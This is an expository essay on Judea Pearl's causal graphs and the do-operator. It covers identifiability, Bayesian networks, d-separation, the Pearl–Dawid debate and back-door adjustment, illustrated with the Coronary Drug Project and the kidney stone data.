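# Pearl's causal graphs and what observational data can show about interventions

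## Observing, intervening and identifiability

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what would happen if somebody changed something, such as if a doctor prescribed a drug or a farmer treated a field. Ordinary statistical methods describe how quantities vary together. That is often enough for prediction, but not for deciding what to do, because one quantity can predict another very well without influencing it. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm.

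The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way of handling such questions with causal graphs, which show variables as points and direct influences as arrows between them. In the 1980s he used graphs of this kind to organise probabilities. From the 1990s on he used them to work out what an intervention would do, and when an investigator can compute the answer from observational data, meaning records of what happened when nobody set the variables on purpose.

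### Who takes the drug

Patients who take a drug may do better for reasons other than the drug. Between 1966 and 1969, the Coronary Drug Project randomly assigned 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack to a placebo or one of several drugs, including clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood. According to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died within five years, against 24.6% of those who took less. But the clofibrate group as a whole had nearly the same death rate as the placebo group, 18.2% against 19.4%.

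The placebo group explains the puzzle. Men who took their inert pills faithfully also died less often than men who did not, by 10.9 percentage points over five years, and the pills are unlikely to be the reason. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) compared men who were alike in 39 characteristics at the start of the trial, including smoking, physical activity and blood pressure, and who remained alike at later check-ups. In the main analysis, the gap shrank to 0.01 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2, so the data are compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction. An earlier, simpler analysis by Murray and Hernán had cut the gap to 2.5 points, with a narrower interval. The most likely explanation for both results is that the habits and health of the men who took their pills accounted for most of the original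 gap.

Let X be the treatment and Y the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of their values, and we can learn only this distribution from observational data on X and Y, however much we collect. Dividing P(x, y) by P(x) gives the observational conditional probability P(y|x), the share of people with outcome y among those who happen to have X = x. A doctor wants to know the share who would have outcome y if somebody imposed treatment x on everyone. Pearl writes this interventional probability as P(y|do(x)), and it is the causal effect of X on Y.

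The two numbers differ when treatment and outcome have a common cause. For example, a man's general health may influence both whether he takes his pills and whether he survives. Confounding is the association that such a common cause produces. X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if, once Z is known, learning X does not change the probability of Y; in symbols, P(y|x, z) = P(y|z). If health and habits accounted for the whole link between taking placebo pills and survival, pill-taking and survival would be independent given health and habits.

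Confounding can reverse the apparent sign of an effect as well as exaggerate its size. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary population in which a drug that lowers survival overall appears to raise it. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Only resistant patients have hypertension, and 95% of them do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest. Among resistant patients, everyone who takes the drug survives, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among the other patients, everyone who takes it dies, whereas 30% would have survived without it.

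In the records of this population, 74% of the treated survive and only 32% of the untreated. If everybody took the drug, only the resistant quarter would survive, a rate of 25%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%. The records mislead because doctors mostly give the drug to the patients it helps. Resistant patients make up about three quarters of the treated and a twentieth of the untreated, so a patient who takes the drug is usually one who would probably survive without it.

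### Graphs and structural equations

In this example's graph, one arrow runs from hypertension to the drug and another from the drug to survival. Resistance affects both hypertension and survival but is not recorded. The graph shows such hidden common causes as dashed arcs with an arrowhead at each end, so a dashed arc joins hypertension and survival.

In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B makes A a parent of B and B a child of A. A variable is an ancestor of B, and B is its descendant, if following the arrows forwards from that variable leads to B. Hypertension is therefore an ancestor of survival without being its parent. A path is any run of connected points, whichever way the arrows point. Two paths link the drug to survival. One is the arrow between them, and the other, which carries the misleading association, runs back to hypertension and then along the dashed arc. Pearl's causal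 graphs contain no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. They are called directed acyclic graphs.

Behind each graph stand equations. The geneticist Sewall Wright used them in the 1920s, and in his notation a symptom y depends on a disease x through

y = βx + u,

where β measures the strength of the influence and u, the disturbance, gathers up every other factor that affects the symptom. Algebra permits turning this round into x = (y − u)/β, which a careless reader might take to mean that symptoms produce diseases. Wright therefore drew an arrow from x to y beside the equation. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, kept the one-way reading and dropped the straight lines. Each variable gets an equation of the form

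xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ),

in which paᵢ stands for the values of its parents, εᵢ for its disturbance, and fᵢ for any function at all. The equals sign means "is determined by", in that direction only.

A structural causal model consists of the full set of such equations and a probability distribution for the disturbances. Anyone who has the model can generate data by drawing the disturbances at random and computing each variable after its parents. Doing this many times yields the joint distribution. Investigators almost never have the model, only data that it generated and, if they know their subject, some idea of the graph.

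### Replacing an equation

Pearl defines the intervention do(x) as replacing the equation that determines X with X = x, while leaving every other equation and all the disturbances unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow and arc that points into X. The idea of deleting an equation goes back to economists, including Strotz and Wold in 1960. In the imaginary population, the intervention replaces the doctors' prescribing habits with the rule "everyone gets the drug", which gives the figure of 25%.

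Sometimes seeing and doing give the same answer, and it helps to know why. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, works through a chain in which Z influences X and X influences Y:

z = f_Z(u_Z), x = f_X(z, u_X), y = f_Y(x, u_Y),

with three disturbances that are independent of one another. Under do(x₀) the middle equation becomes x = x₀, and the average outcome is the average of f_Y(x₀, u_Y) over the distribution of u_Y. Now suppose that an observer merely picks out the cases in which X happened to equal x₀. The average outcome among them is the average of f_Y(x₀, u_Y) over whatever values u_Y takes in those cases. But X depends only on u_Z and u_X, and neither carries any information about u_Y, so the selection makes no difference and the two averages agree. With a hidden common cause of X and Y this last step fails: cases with X = x₀ would have an unusual mix of u_Y.

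The definition assumes that changing one equation leaves the others intact. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) illustrate the method with a job-training programme. Better educated or more motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Intervening means assigning people to the programme while keeping the equation for employment unchanged. They add that the assumption can fail in real systems. Administering a treatment may change how a patient behaves or how somebody measures the outcome, and then the old equation for Y no longer holds.

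The cleanest illustration of the whole distinction needs only two dice. In a game that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, someone rolls the dice out of sight and announces two numbers, their sum X and their difference Y:

X = U₁ + U₂, Y = U₁ − U₂.

Let X be the announced sum of two dice and Y the difference between them. Six of the thirty-six possible rolls are doubles, so P(Y = 0) is 1/6. A player who hears that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show one, so P(Y = 0|X = 2) = 1. Suppose instead that the announcer reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This replaces the equation for X with X = 2 and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. The dice are unaffected, so P(Y = 0|do(X = 2)) is still 1/6. Observing X = 2 in the original game therefore determines Y, even though X has no effect on Y. The graph of the game has no arrow between X and Y, only a dashed arc for the dice they share.

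Pearl sorts questions into three levels, often called seeing, doing and imagining. A seeing question asks what a symptom reveals about a disease, a doing question asks whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin, and an imagining question asks whether a headache that has gone would have gone without the aspirin. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) contrasts third-level questions, which are counterfactual and look back on events that have already happened, with second-level questions, which look forward. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet. A player who stands to win $10,000 by calling a coin toss correctly calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads is neither better nor worse than calling tails, so the interventional effect of the call is zero, but calling tails on this toss would have won the player $10,000. Bareinboim and colleagues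 proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the levels above it.

### When data and graph determine an effect

If observational data alone cannot determine P(y|do(x)), assumptions must supply the rest, and a causal graph expresses these through the arrows and arcs it omits. An arrow from A to B allows for an influence of any strength, including none. A missing arrow rules out direct influence, and a missing arc rules out a hidden common cause. Pearl's chain from Z to X to Y therefore makes seven assumptions, because it omits four arrows (X to Z, Y to X, Z to Y and Y to Z) and three arcs. Observational data cannot test any of the seven by itself, but together they imply that Z and Y are independent given X, which the data can test. This independence can be read off the graph using a test on paths called d-separation. Adding arrows or arcs to a graph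 removes assumptions, which makes the graph safer but less useful.

Pearl's 1995 paper defines the point at which the assumptions suffice. The causal effect of X on Y is identifiable if the graph, together with any positive distribution of the observed variables that is compatible with it, yields a single value for P(y|do(x)). "Positive" means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Put in terms of models, for every pair M₁ and M₂ that share the graph G,

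P₁(v) = P₂(v) > 0 implies P₁(y|do(x)) = P₂(y|do(x)),

where v stands for the values of all the observed variables. The models may differ in their functions and their disturbances as much as they like. So long as they agree on everything an observer could record, they must agree on the effect.

This form of the definition also gives a way to prove that an effect is not identifiable, which is to find two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution but different effects. In the dice example, X = U₁ + U₂ can stay as it is while Y is computed from the sum, as Y = X − 2U₂. This equals U₁ − U₂, so every roll produces the same numbers as before, and listening to the announcer cannot distinguish the two games. Setting X to 2 gives Y = 0 with probability 1/6 in both games, since in the new game Y is then 0 exactly when the second die shows one. But if X is set to 3, Y in the new game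 becomes 3 − 2U₂, which is odd and so never 0, while in the original game Y is still 0 with probability 1/6. A graph with both the arrow from X to Y and the arc allows both games, so the effect is not identifiable from that graph. Someone who knows that the sum has no influence on the difference can leave out the arrow, which excludes the second game.

Strictly, the dice fall outside Pearl's definition, because their distribution is not positive (a sum of 2 never goes with a difference of 1). Wright's equation supplies a pair of models that meets the condition. Measure the disease and the symptom on scales with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, is then

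Cov(X, Y) = β + Cov(u_X, u_Y),

where u_X and u_Y are the two disturbances. Suppose the data show a covariance of 0.5. One model has β = 0.5 and unrelated disturbances. Another has β = 0 and disturbances with a covariance of 0.5, the work of some hidden common cause. If all the disturbances follow bell curves, the two models generate the same joint distribution, and it gives every pair of values some density. Yet raising X by one unit raises Y by half a unit on average in the first model and does nothing in the second. With both an arrow and an arc between X and Y, then, the effect is not identifiable. Remove the arc, and the second term must be zero, which leaves 0.5 as the only possible value of β.

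Identifiability does not depend on sample size. The definition assumes that the joint distribution is known, as it would be with unlimited data, and an investigator could estimate an identifiable effect ever more closely as records accumulated. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, object that this can be of little help to someone with a few hundred records. They propose asking instead whether a computer search can find an estimator that comes within a chosen margin of the truth with a chosen probability, given a fixed sample size and a prior distribution over the models that might have produced the data. This is a different and practical question, but its answer depends on the prior and the search, whereas the answer to Pearl's depends only on the graph.

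Collecting more data reduces sampling error but does not solve identification problems. Pearl contrasts causal assumptions with the initial guess about a parameter in Bayesian statistics. The influence of that guess tends to fade as the sample grows, while the influence of a causal assumption remains substantial at any sample size. Ten times as many men in the Coronary Drug Project would have narrowed Murray and Hernán's interval, but would not have settled whether the 39 characteristics and the later check-ups covered everything that affects both whether a man takes his pills and whether he survives.

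## A burglar alarm and the two ways to read an arrow

Pearl first used graphs to organise probabilities. In these graphs, which he called Bayesian networks and set out in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, an arrow need not stand for an influence. The same graph can therefore be read as a claim about which quantities are independent of which, or as a claim about what would happen if somebody intervened. A burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off, an example of the kind Pearl used in the book, shows where the two readings agree and where they differ.

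### Rules that mishandled an earthquake

In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs meant to reason from evidence as a specialist would. MYCIN, which diagnosed meningitis and blood infections, stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". Each rule had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that represented how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the hypothesis. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, uses a story about a Mr Holmes to explain why this approach broke down.

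Dr Watson, a neighbour who likes practical jokes, telephones Holmes to say that he can hear Holmes's burglar alarm. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, reports the same. Watson's call supports the alarm with a factor of 0.5 and Mrs Gibbons's with 0.9, and the model combines them as 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the factor for the burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Heckerman showed that a positive factor C is equivalent to multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by 1/(1 − C), so the two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by about 17.

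Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can trigger the alarm, and the radio reports one, which should make him worry less about burglars. Under the rules, however, the newscast raises belief in an earthquake, which raises belief in the alarm, which raises belief in a burglary. With Heckerman's factors for the two extra rules, 0.9998 and 0.95, the multiplier rises to about 80. Adding a rule that an earthquake makes a burglary less likely does not fix this, because the rule would also apply on days when nobody had telephoned, even though an earthquake has no bearing on burglars then. The programmer ends up writing a separate rule for every combination of observations.

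In 1987 Heckerman and Horvitz traced such errors to the model's treatment of uncertain rules as logical ones. Pearl's 1988 book then distinguished two properties of logical rules. If two lines are parallel, for example, they never meet, however we learned that they are parallel and whatever else we know. Uncertain rules lack both properties. What the alarm implies about burglars depends on why Holmes believes it sounded. A neighbour's call gives him reason to suspect a burglary, but an earthquake does not. In an interview with Edge, an online magazine, Pearl described his alternative as an attempt "to model the domain rather than the procedures" that a program applies to it.

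### One table for each variable

In a Bayesian network each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁|pa₁) × P(x₂|pa₂) × … × P(xₙ|paₙ).

This is the factorisation of the distribution. To see where it comes from, number the variables so that parents come before their children. By the rules of probability, any joint distribution equals P(x₁) × P(x₂|x₁) × … × P(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The network adds the assumption that once we know a variable's parents, the other earlier variables carry no further information about it, so each factor needs to mention only the parents. For Holmes, with b for burglary, e for earthquake, a for alarm, n for newscast, and w and g for the calls from Watson and Mrs Gibbons, the product is

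P(b, e, a, n, w, g) = P(b) P(e) P(a|b, e) P(n|e) P(w|a) P(g|a).

Burglary and earthquake need one number each, the alarm needs four (one for each combination of its two parents), and the newscast and the two calls need two each. That makes 12, where a full table for six yes-or-no variables needs 2⁶ − 1 = 63. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. *Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991) describes a five-variable network that needs 10 numbers instead of 31. Joining it to a copy of itself makes a ten-variable network that needs 21 instead of 1,023. The tables are also always consistent with one another, which isn't guaranteed when an expert supplies probabilities piecemeal. Charniak gives the example of P(a|b) = 0.7, P(b|a) = 0.3 and P(b) = 0.5, which together would make P(a) greater than 1.

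Holmes gets sensible answers from Heckerman's twelve numbers. The probability of a burglary starts at 1 in 10,000, and the two calls raise it to about 1 in 630. This multiplies the odds by 16, close to the 17 that the certainty factors give, since the rules handle this simple case well enough. The newscast then lowers the probability to about 1 in 1,700, whereas the rules would have raised it. Without any calls, the newscast would leave it at 1 in 10,000.

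All the arrows in Holmes's network run from cause to effect, but they do not have to. Holmes could reverse the arrow between earthquake and newscast, fill in new tables and represent the same distribution. Cause-to-effect order was mainly a convenience for the person who supplied the numbers. Doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how often a symptom indicates the disease. The first figure is also more stable, because the second changes whenever the disease, or another disease with the same symptom, becomes more common. Charniak adopted Pearl's name for the networks because it is "completely neutral" about whether they represent beliefs, causes or something else.

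### Chains, forks and colliders

Simpler numbers show the alarm's peculiar behaviour more clearly. Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake are independent, that each has a probability of 0.1, and that either one sets off the alarm for certain, while nothing else does. The alarm stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it sounds with probability 0.19. Every burglary sets it off, and therefore

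P(burglary|alarm) = 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53.

If Holmes learns that there was an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.1. The earthquake guaranteed the alarm, so the sound no longer carries any information about burglars. If he learns instead that there was no earthquake, he can be certain of a burglary. The two events were unrelated, and they have become strongly related only because Holmes knows about something that both of them affect. Researchers call this explaining away.

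The alarm is a collider on the path burglary → alarm ← earthquake because two arrowheads meet there. A path with a collider carries no association until we learn the value of the collider or one of its descendants. Watson's call is a descendant of the alarm, so learning whether he called also links burglary and earthquake, but more weakly than learning whether the alarm sounded.

Paths without a collider behave in the opposite way. In the chain burglary → alarm → Watson's call, a burglary makes the call more likely, but once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, learning whether there was a burglary doesn't change the probability of the call. In the fork alarm ← earthquake → newscast, the alarm and the newscast are associated because the earthquake causes both, and the association disappears once Holmes knows whether there was an earthquake. Certainty factors also mishandled forks. Heckerman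 describes radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl, all based on a single telephone interview. The rules would count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

D-separation applies this reasoning to whole graphs. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a textbook section on causality, defines it as follows. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either

- the path contains a chain i → j → k or a fork i ← j → k whose middle variable j is in Z, or
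- the path contains a collider i → j ← k, and neither j nor any descendant of j is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are then independent given Z in every distribution that the network can produce. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) proves the converse as well, so d-separation finds all the independencies that follow from the graph, and only those. A computer can run the test quickly, even on large graphs. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) proves a matching result for functions instead of probabilities. If some path between two variables is unblocked, there are functions for the graph under which changing one variable changes the other.

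Pearl uses a lawn to show how this can help check a graph. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler's setting, either rain or the sprinkler can wet the grass, and wet grass is slippery. Five of the ten pairs of variables have no arrow between them, and the graph implies that each of these pairs is independent given some set of the other variables. For example, rain and sprinkler must be independent given the season, and sprinkler and slipperiness must be independent given whether the grass is wet. If records of a real lawn contradict any of these independences, the graph is wrong.

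The previous section's chain Z → X → Y encodes seven assumptions but has only one testable implication, that Z and Y are independent given X. Pearl (2001), in *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*, uses it as an example of assumptions that observational data can test only together. For example, the missing arrow from Z to Y represents the assumption that Z has no direct effect on Y. If the investigator assumes nothing else, a hidden common cause of Z and Y could produce any observed association between them, so observational data could not refute this assumption. The independence follows only when the other assumptions exclude such alternatives.

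If Z and Y remain associated given X, at least one of the seven assumptions is false, but the data do not show which. If they are independent given X, some of the assumptions may still be false. A hidden common cause of Z and X would leave the independence intact, because X would still block the path it creates. A hidden common cause of X and Y would normally destroy the independence, because X would become a collider on the path Z → X ↔ Y, and learning X would open that path. The fork Z ← X → Y and the reversed chain Z ← X ← Y pass the same test as the original chain, even though X has no effect on Y in the reversed chain. This is an instance of a general theorem about graphs that share a distribution.

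### Sounding the alarm by hand

Suppose Holmes sets off the alarm himself by pressing a test button. Neighbours who hear it may fear a burglary, but Holmes has no reason to. The probability of a burglary is still 0.1, not 0.53. Similarly, under the simple numbers, a silent alarm proves that there was no burglary, but cutting the alarm's wires would not prevent one.

A Bayesian network gives these answers if its arrows are causal. Each factor P(xᵢ|paᵢ) then comes from one structural equation, with a disturbance independent of all the others. Replacing the equation for one variable removes that variable's factor and leaves the rest unchanged. In the alarm network the joint distribution is P(b) P(e) P(a|b, e). Under do(alarm = on) the third factor disappears and leaves P(b) P(e), in which a burglary has a probability of 0.1. Pearl calls the general formula the truncated product. For combinations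 of values in which Xⱼ equals the imposed value xⱼ it reads

P(x₁, …, xₙ|do(xⱼ)) = P(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(xⱼ|paⱼ),

and for all other combinations the probability is zero. The division simply cancels the factor for Xⱼ. Neither the form of the functions nor the distribution of the disturbances appears, so someone who trusts the graph can predict the result of an action from observational data alone. The formula does require independent disturbances, which means that no dashed arc joins any of the variables. The imaginary drug in the previous section falls outside it for that reason.

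Causal order also makes other changes easy to represent. Putting a tent over Pearl's lawn stops rain from wetting the grass, so we delete one arrow from the graph. A network with the same distribution but arrows that run against the direction of causation would need a much more elaborate revision.

The smallest possible network shows how much depends on the direction. Say that there is a fire with probability 0.2, and that smoke appears with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.15 if there is none. The arrow Fire → Smoke with these three numbers gives a joint distribution in which fire and smoke occur together with probability 0.18. Now draw Smoke → Fire instead, and use Bayes' rule to work out the new tables. Smoke has a probability of 0.3, and a fire has a probability of 0.6 given smoke and about 0.03 given none. The product for fire and smoke together is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, as before,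 and the other three combinations agree too. Read as claims about probability, the two networks are the same. Read causally, they make different predictions:

| Action | Prediction of Fire → Smoke | Prediction of Smoke → Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Clear away the smoke | Fire has probability 0.20 | Fire has probability 0.03 |
| Put out the fire | Smoke has probability 0.15 | Smoke has probability 0.30 |

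Everybody knows from experience of fires which column is right, but no table of how often fire and smoke occur together contains that information. Knowing which event came first is not always enough either. Pearl's 2001 essay describes a switch that turns on two lights, one a split second before the other. The switch may work each light separately, or it may turn on the earlier light, which then turns on the later one. The probabilities and timing are identical in both arrangements, but interfering with the earlier light affects the later one only in the second.

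### Pearl's change of mind

In *Preface to the First Edition* of *Causality*, a book first published in 2000, Pearl (2013) recalls how he moved between the two readings. He wrote his 1988 book "within the empiricist tradition", which treats probabilistic relationships as the foundation of knowledge and causality as a handy way of abbreviating them. He later came to believe the reverse, that causal relationships are the building blocks and probabilities are surface phenomena they produce. This is a recollection, but it fits the networks of the time. Three years after the 1988 book, Charniak still drew the arrows by thinking about causes and then used them only to decide which variables were independent.

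The 2001 essay gives the reasons. Pearl became a Bayesian in 1971 because he was persuaded that people should express what they know as probabilities and combine it with data. He still wanted to use what people know, but much of it consists of facts such as "symptoms do not cause disease", which cannot be stated in the language of probability. That language can express that disease and symptom go together, but this is equally true in both directions. He therefore needed new notation, which statisticians did not welcome. One wrote that unless it belonged to some new theory of probability, "'metaphysics' may remain the leading explanation". By 2019 Pearl was advising anyone drawing an arrow to ask an expert which variable responds to the other, rather than whether the two are dependent.

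### Dawid's warning

Philip Dawid, a statistician at Cambridge, accepts that graphs can have a precise causal meaning, but he objects that people switch between the probabilistic and causal meanings without noticing. In *Beware of the DAG!* (Dawid, 2010; DAG stands for directed acyclic graph), he argued that methods that draw causal conclusions from independencies in observational data need far more explicit justification than they usually get. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024), he calls the mistake reification, which means treating a feature of the graph as a feature of the world. He compares an arrow in a probabilistic graph to a construction line on an architect's plan, which helps with the drawing but doesn't represent any part of the house.

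He makes the point with a different procedure, moralisation, which gives the same answers as d-separation. To find out whether burglary and earthquake are independent given the alarm, you keep only those three variables and their ancestors, join any two parents of the same child that have no arrow between them, and then erase all the arrowheads. If every remaining route from burglary to earthquake runs through the alarm, they are independent given the alarm. Here they are not, because they are both parents of the alarm and so have been joined directly. If the question doesn't involve the alarm, you leave it out at the first step, and no link appears. The arrows only determine which variables to keep and which to join, and the resulting graph is undirected.

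Dawid proposes a separate notation for causal questions. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) treats causal inference as a problem of choosing an action, and compares the observational and interventional regimes in which data might arise. For a variable A he adds a regime indicator F_A. The setting F_A = a means that somebody has set A to a, and an idle setting means that nobody has interfered. The investigator chooses the indicator's setting, so it is not random, but the ordinary rules of conditional independence still apply. The strongest useful assumption is that B is independent of F_A given A, which means that the distribution of B given A is the same whether A took its value naturally or somebody imposed it. For the men in the Coronary Drug Project, this would require faithful pill-takers to die at the same rate whether they chose to take their pills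 or somebody made them, which is unlikely.

Adding an indicator F that points to smoke removes the ambiguity between the two fire-and-smoke networks, because the graphs then imply different independencies. In F → Smoke ← Fire, smoke is a collider, so fire is independent of F, and clearing the smoke has no effect on the fire. In F → Smoke → Fire, fire is independent of F only given smoke, and clearing the smoke does affect the fire. Similarly, in F → Alarm ← Burglary, the burglary is independent of whether Holmes has pressed the button.

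### Pearl's reply

Dawid developed the scheme further in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020). Pearl replied in *Causation and decision* (2022), accepting that with regime indicators the scheme can do everything his own can on questions about actions. He had used such a variable himself when he introduced the do-operator in 1993, but dropped it because only someone who already knows the direction of the arrows can put the indicator in the right place. The graphs Smoke → Fire and Fire → Smoke imply the same observational independencies, but adding F to the first gives the wrong answer. Because the causal knowledge has to be in the graph from the start, Pearl saw no point in cluttering it with extra variables.

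He also argues that people do not hold their knowledge as statements about conditional independence. After 37 years with Dawid's notation, he still cannot look at a list of four such statements and be sure that none is missing a symbol. With a graph, he may be unsure whether an arrow belongs, but he can always tell whether the graph represents what he does know, for example that roosters do not cause the sunrise. He says an arrow records which variable "listens to" which or, without the metaphor, which variable is an argument of the function that determines the other.

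Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, his published response to Pearl, denied that he ever adds indicators to a purely observational graph. He starts with a graph that already contains them and so expresses his causal assumptions. In his view, Pearl's starting graph is the same graph without the indicators, and the two of them essentially agree about where an analysis begins. This seems right, since both accept that observational independencies cannot determine the direction of an arrow and that somebody has to judge it. Pearl's form is easier to draw up and to check against an expert's beliefs. Dawid's makes it harder to forget that every arrow involves an assumption about interventions, and it lets an investigator attach indicators only to the variables on which somebody might really intervene.

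They disagree more seriously about causes that nobody can manipulate. Pearl wants to write that the moon causes the tides without imagining anyone moving the moon. Dawid calls "listening" an obscure metaphor and suggests looking for relationships that stay the same across settings, such as a clinical test whose error rates are the same for everyone who takes it. He offers this as a line of inquiry, not a finished theory.

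The other serious disagreement is about counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug. Pearl objects that Dawid's scheme cannot express them. Dawid replies that structural equations can express them, but that different sets of equations may fit every possible observation and experiment equally well and still give different answers. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, share his worry about one assumption, that the disturbances are independent. They call it untestable and, for most purposes, unnecessary, and note that it lets an investigator compute quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could determine.

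## Kidney stone treatments and the choice of what to adjust for

Pearl and Dawid agree that learning the effect of an action from observational data requires causal assumptions. Investigators need such assumptions even for the routine choice of which variables to adjust for. Adjustment, the usual way to deal with confounding, means comparing treated and untreated people within levels of other variables and then averaging over those levels. A bad choice of variables can make the worse treatment look better.

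Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several ways of treating kidney stones. Of their patients, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole method that removes the stone through a small cut in the skin. A treatment counted as a success if, three months later, the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. By that standard the keyhole method did better, and it cost about half as much. *Confounding*, an essay on the computer scientist Léon Bottou's website, gives the results by size of stone:

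| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole method | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about a related pattern in 1951. It arose because doctors tried to reserve open surgery for patients with large stones, which are harder to clear by either method. Large stones made up 75% of the open-surgery cases and only 23% of the keyhole cases, so the overall rates compare mostly difficult cases with mostly easy ones. The study's highest success rate, 92% for shock waves that break up stones from outside the body, is also an overall rate, so it may also reflect which patients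 doctors chose for the treatment.

### The back-door criterion

In the graph for this study, stone size has arrows to treatment and success, and treatment has an arrow to success. That last arrow is the effect we want to measure, but the path treatment ← stone size → success also connects the two. It is a back-door path, meaning one from treatment to outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) gives a quick test for confounding, which is to delete every arrow that leaves the treatment and see whether an unblocked path still connects it to the outcome. Here the path through stone size still does, so the effect is confounded.

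Pearl's back-door criterion lays down which variables can remove the confounding. A set of variables Z meets it, for the effect of X on Y, if

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y, in the sense of d-separation.

If Z meets the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the causal effect:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z).

Stone size meets it. Among the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, or 51% and 49%. The estimated success rates if everyone had the same treatment are therefore

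- open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83
- keyhole method: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78.

The overall rates in the table are averages of the same four success rates, weighted by P(z|x), the mix of stones each treatment received. The formula weights them by P(z), the mix in the whole population, for both treatments. It can also predict the results of other policies. For example, using the keyhole method for small stones and open surgery for large ones would succeed in about 80% of cases. All these predictions assume that changing how treatments are chosen would not change each treatment's success rate for each kind of patient.

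The adjusted difference of about 5 points could still be due to chance, since its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 12 points.

The adjustment formula follows from the truncated product. The joint distribution here is P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x, z). Imposing a treatment removes the factor P(x|z), which describes how doctors choose treatments. Summing the product of the remaining factors over stone size z gives the formula.

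Real doctors act on much more than stone size, so a general proof has to allow for that. Let W stand for all the parents of X, recorded or not. The truncated product then gives the adjustment formula with W in place of Z. Since X has no influence on Z, Z is independent of X given W, and P(z|x, w) = P(z|w). Since Z blocks the back-door paths, Y is independent of W given X and Z, and P(y|x, z, w) = P(y|x, z). Substituting both gives

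P(y|do(x)) = Σ_w Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z|w) P(w) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z).

Investigators therefore don't need to record everything that influenced the treatment. Greenland and colleagues draw a graph for a study of antihistamines and asthma in schoolchildren. Air pollution influences how reactive a child's airways are and whether the child takes antihistamines. Sex influences reactivity and asthma, and reactivity influences both antihistamine use and asthma. Adjusting for pollution and reactivity, the two parents of antihistamine use, is enough to remove the confounding. Adjusting for sex and reactivity is also enough, and doesn't require measuring pollution. Adjusting for reactivity alone is not enough, because reactivity is a collider between pollution and sex, and adjusting for it creates an association between them.

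### The same numbers with blood pressure

Now suppose the table came from a different study, in which 350 patients took drug A and 350 took drug B. Doctors chose the drugs without regard to anything that affects recovery, and a nurse measured everyone's blood pressure a month later. Drug A has the numbers for open surgery, and drug B has the numbers for the keyhole method. Normal blood pressure replaces small stones, and high blood pressure replaces large ones. Drug B therefore left 270 patients with normal blood pressure, while drug A left only 87.

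In this graph the arrow runs from the drug to blood pressure. No arrow points into the drug, so there is no back-door path and the overall rates already give the causal effects. Drug B is better, at 83% against 78% for drug A. Blood pressure fails the back-door criterion because it is a descendant of the treatment. Adjusting for it would give 83% for drug A and 78% for drug B, which would lead to recommending the wrong drug. The formula would use the same share of patients with normal blood pressure for both drugs, although drug B helps patients partly by increasing that share.

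We cannot tell from the data which graph is correct. Both have an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence, and each can produce every possible joint distribution of the three variables.

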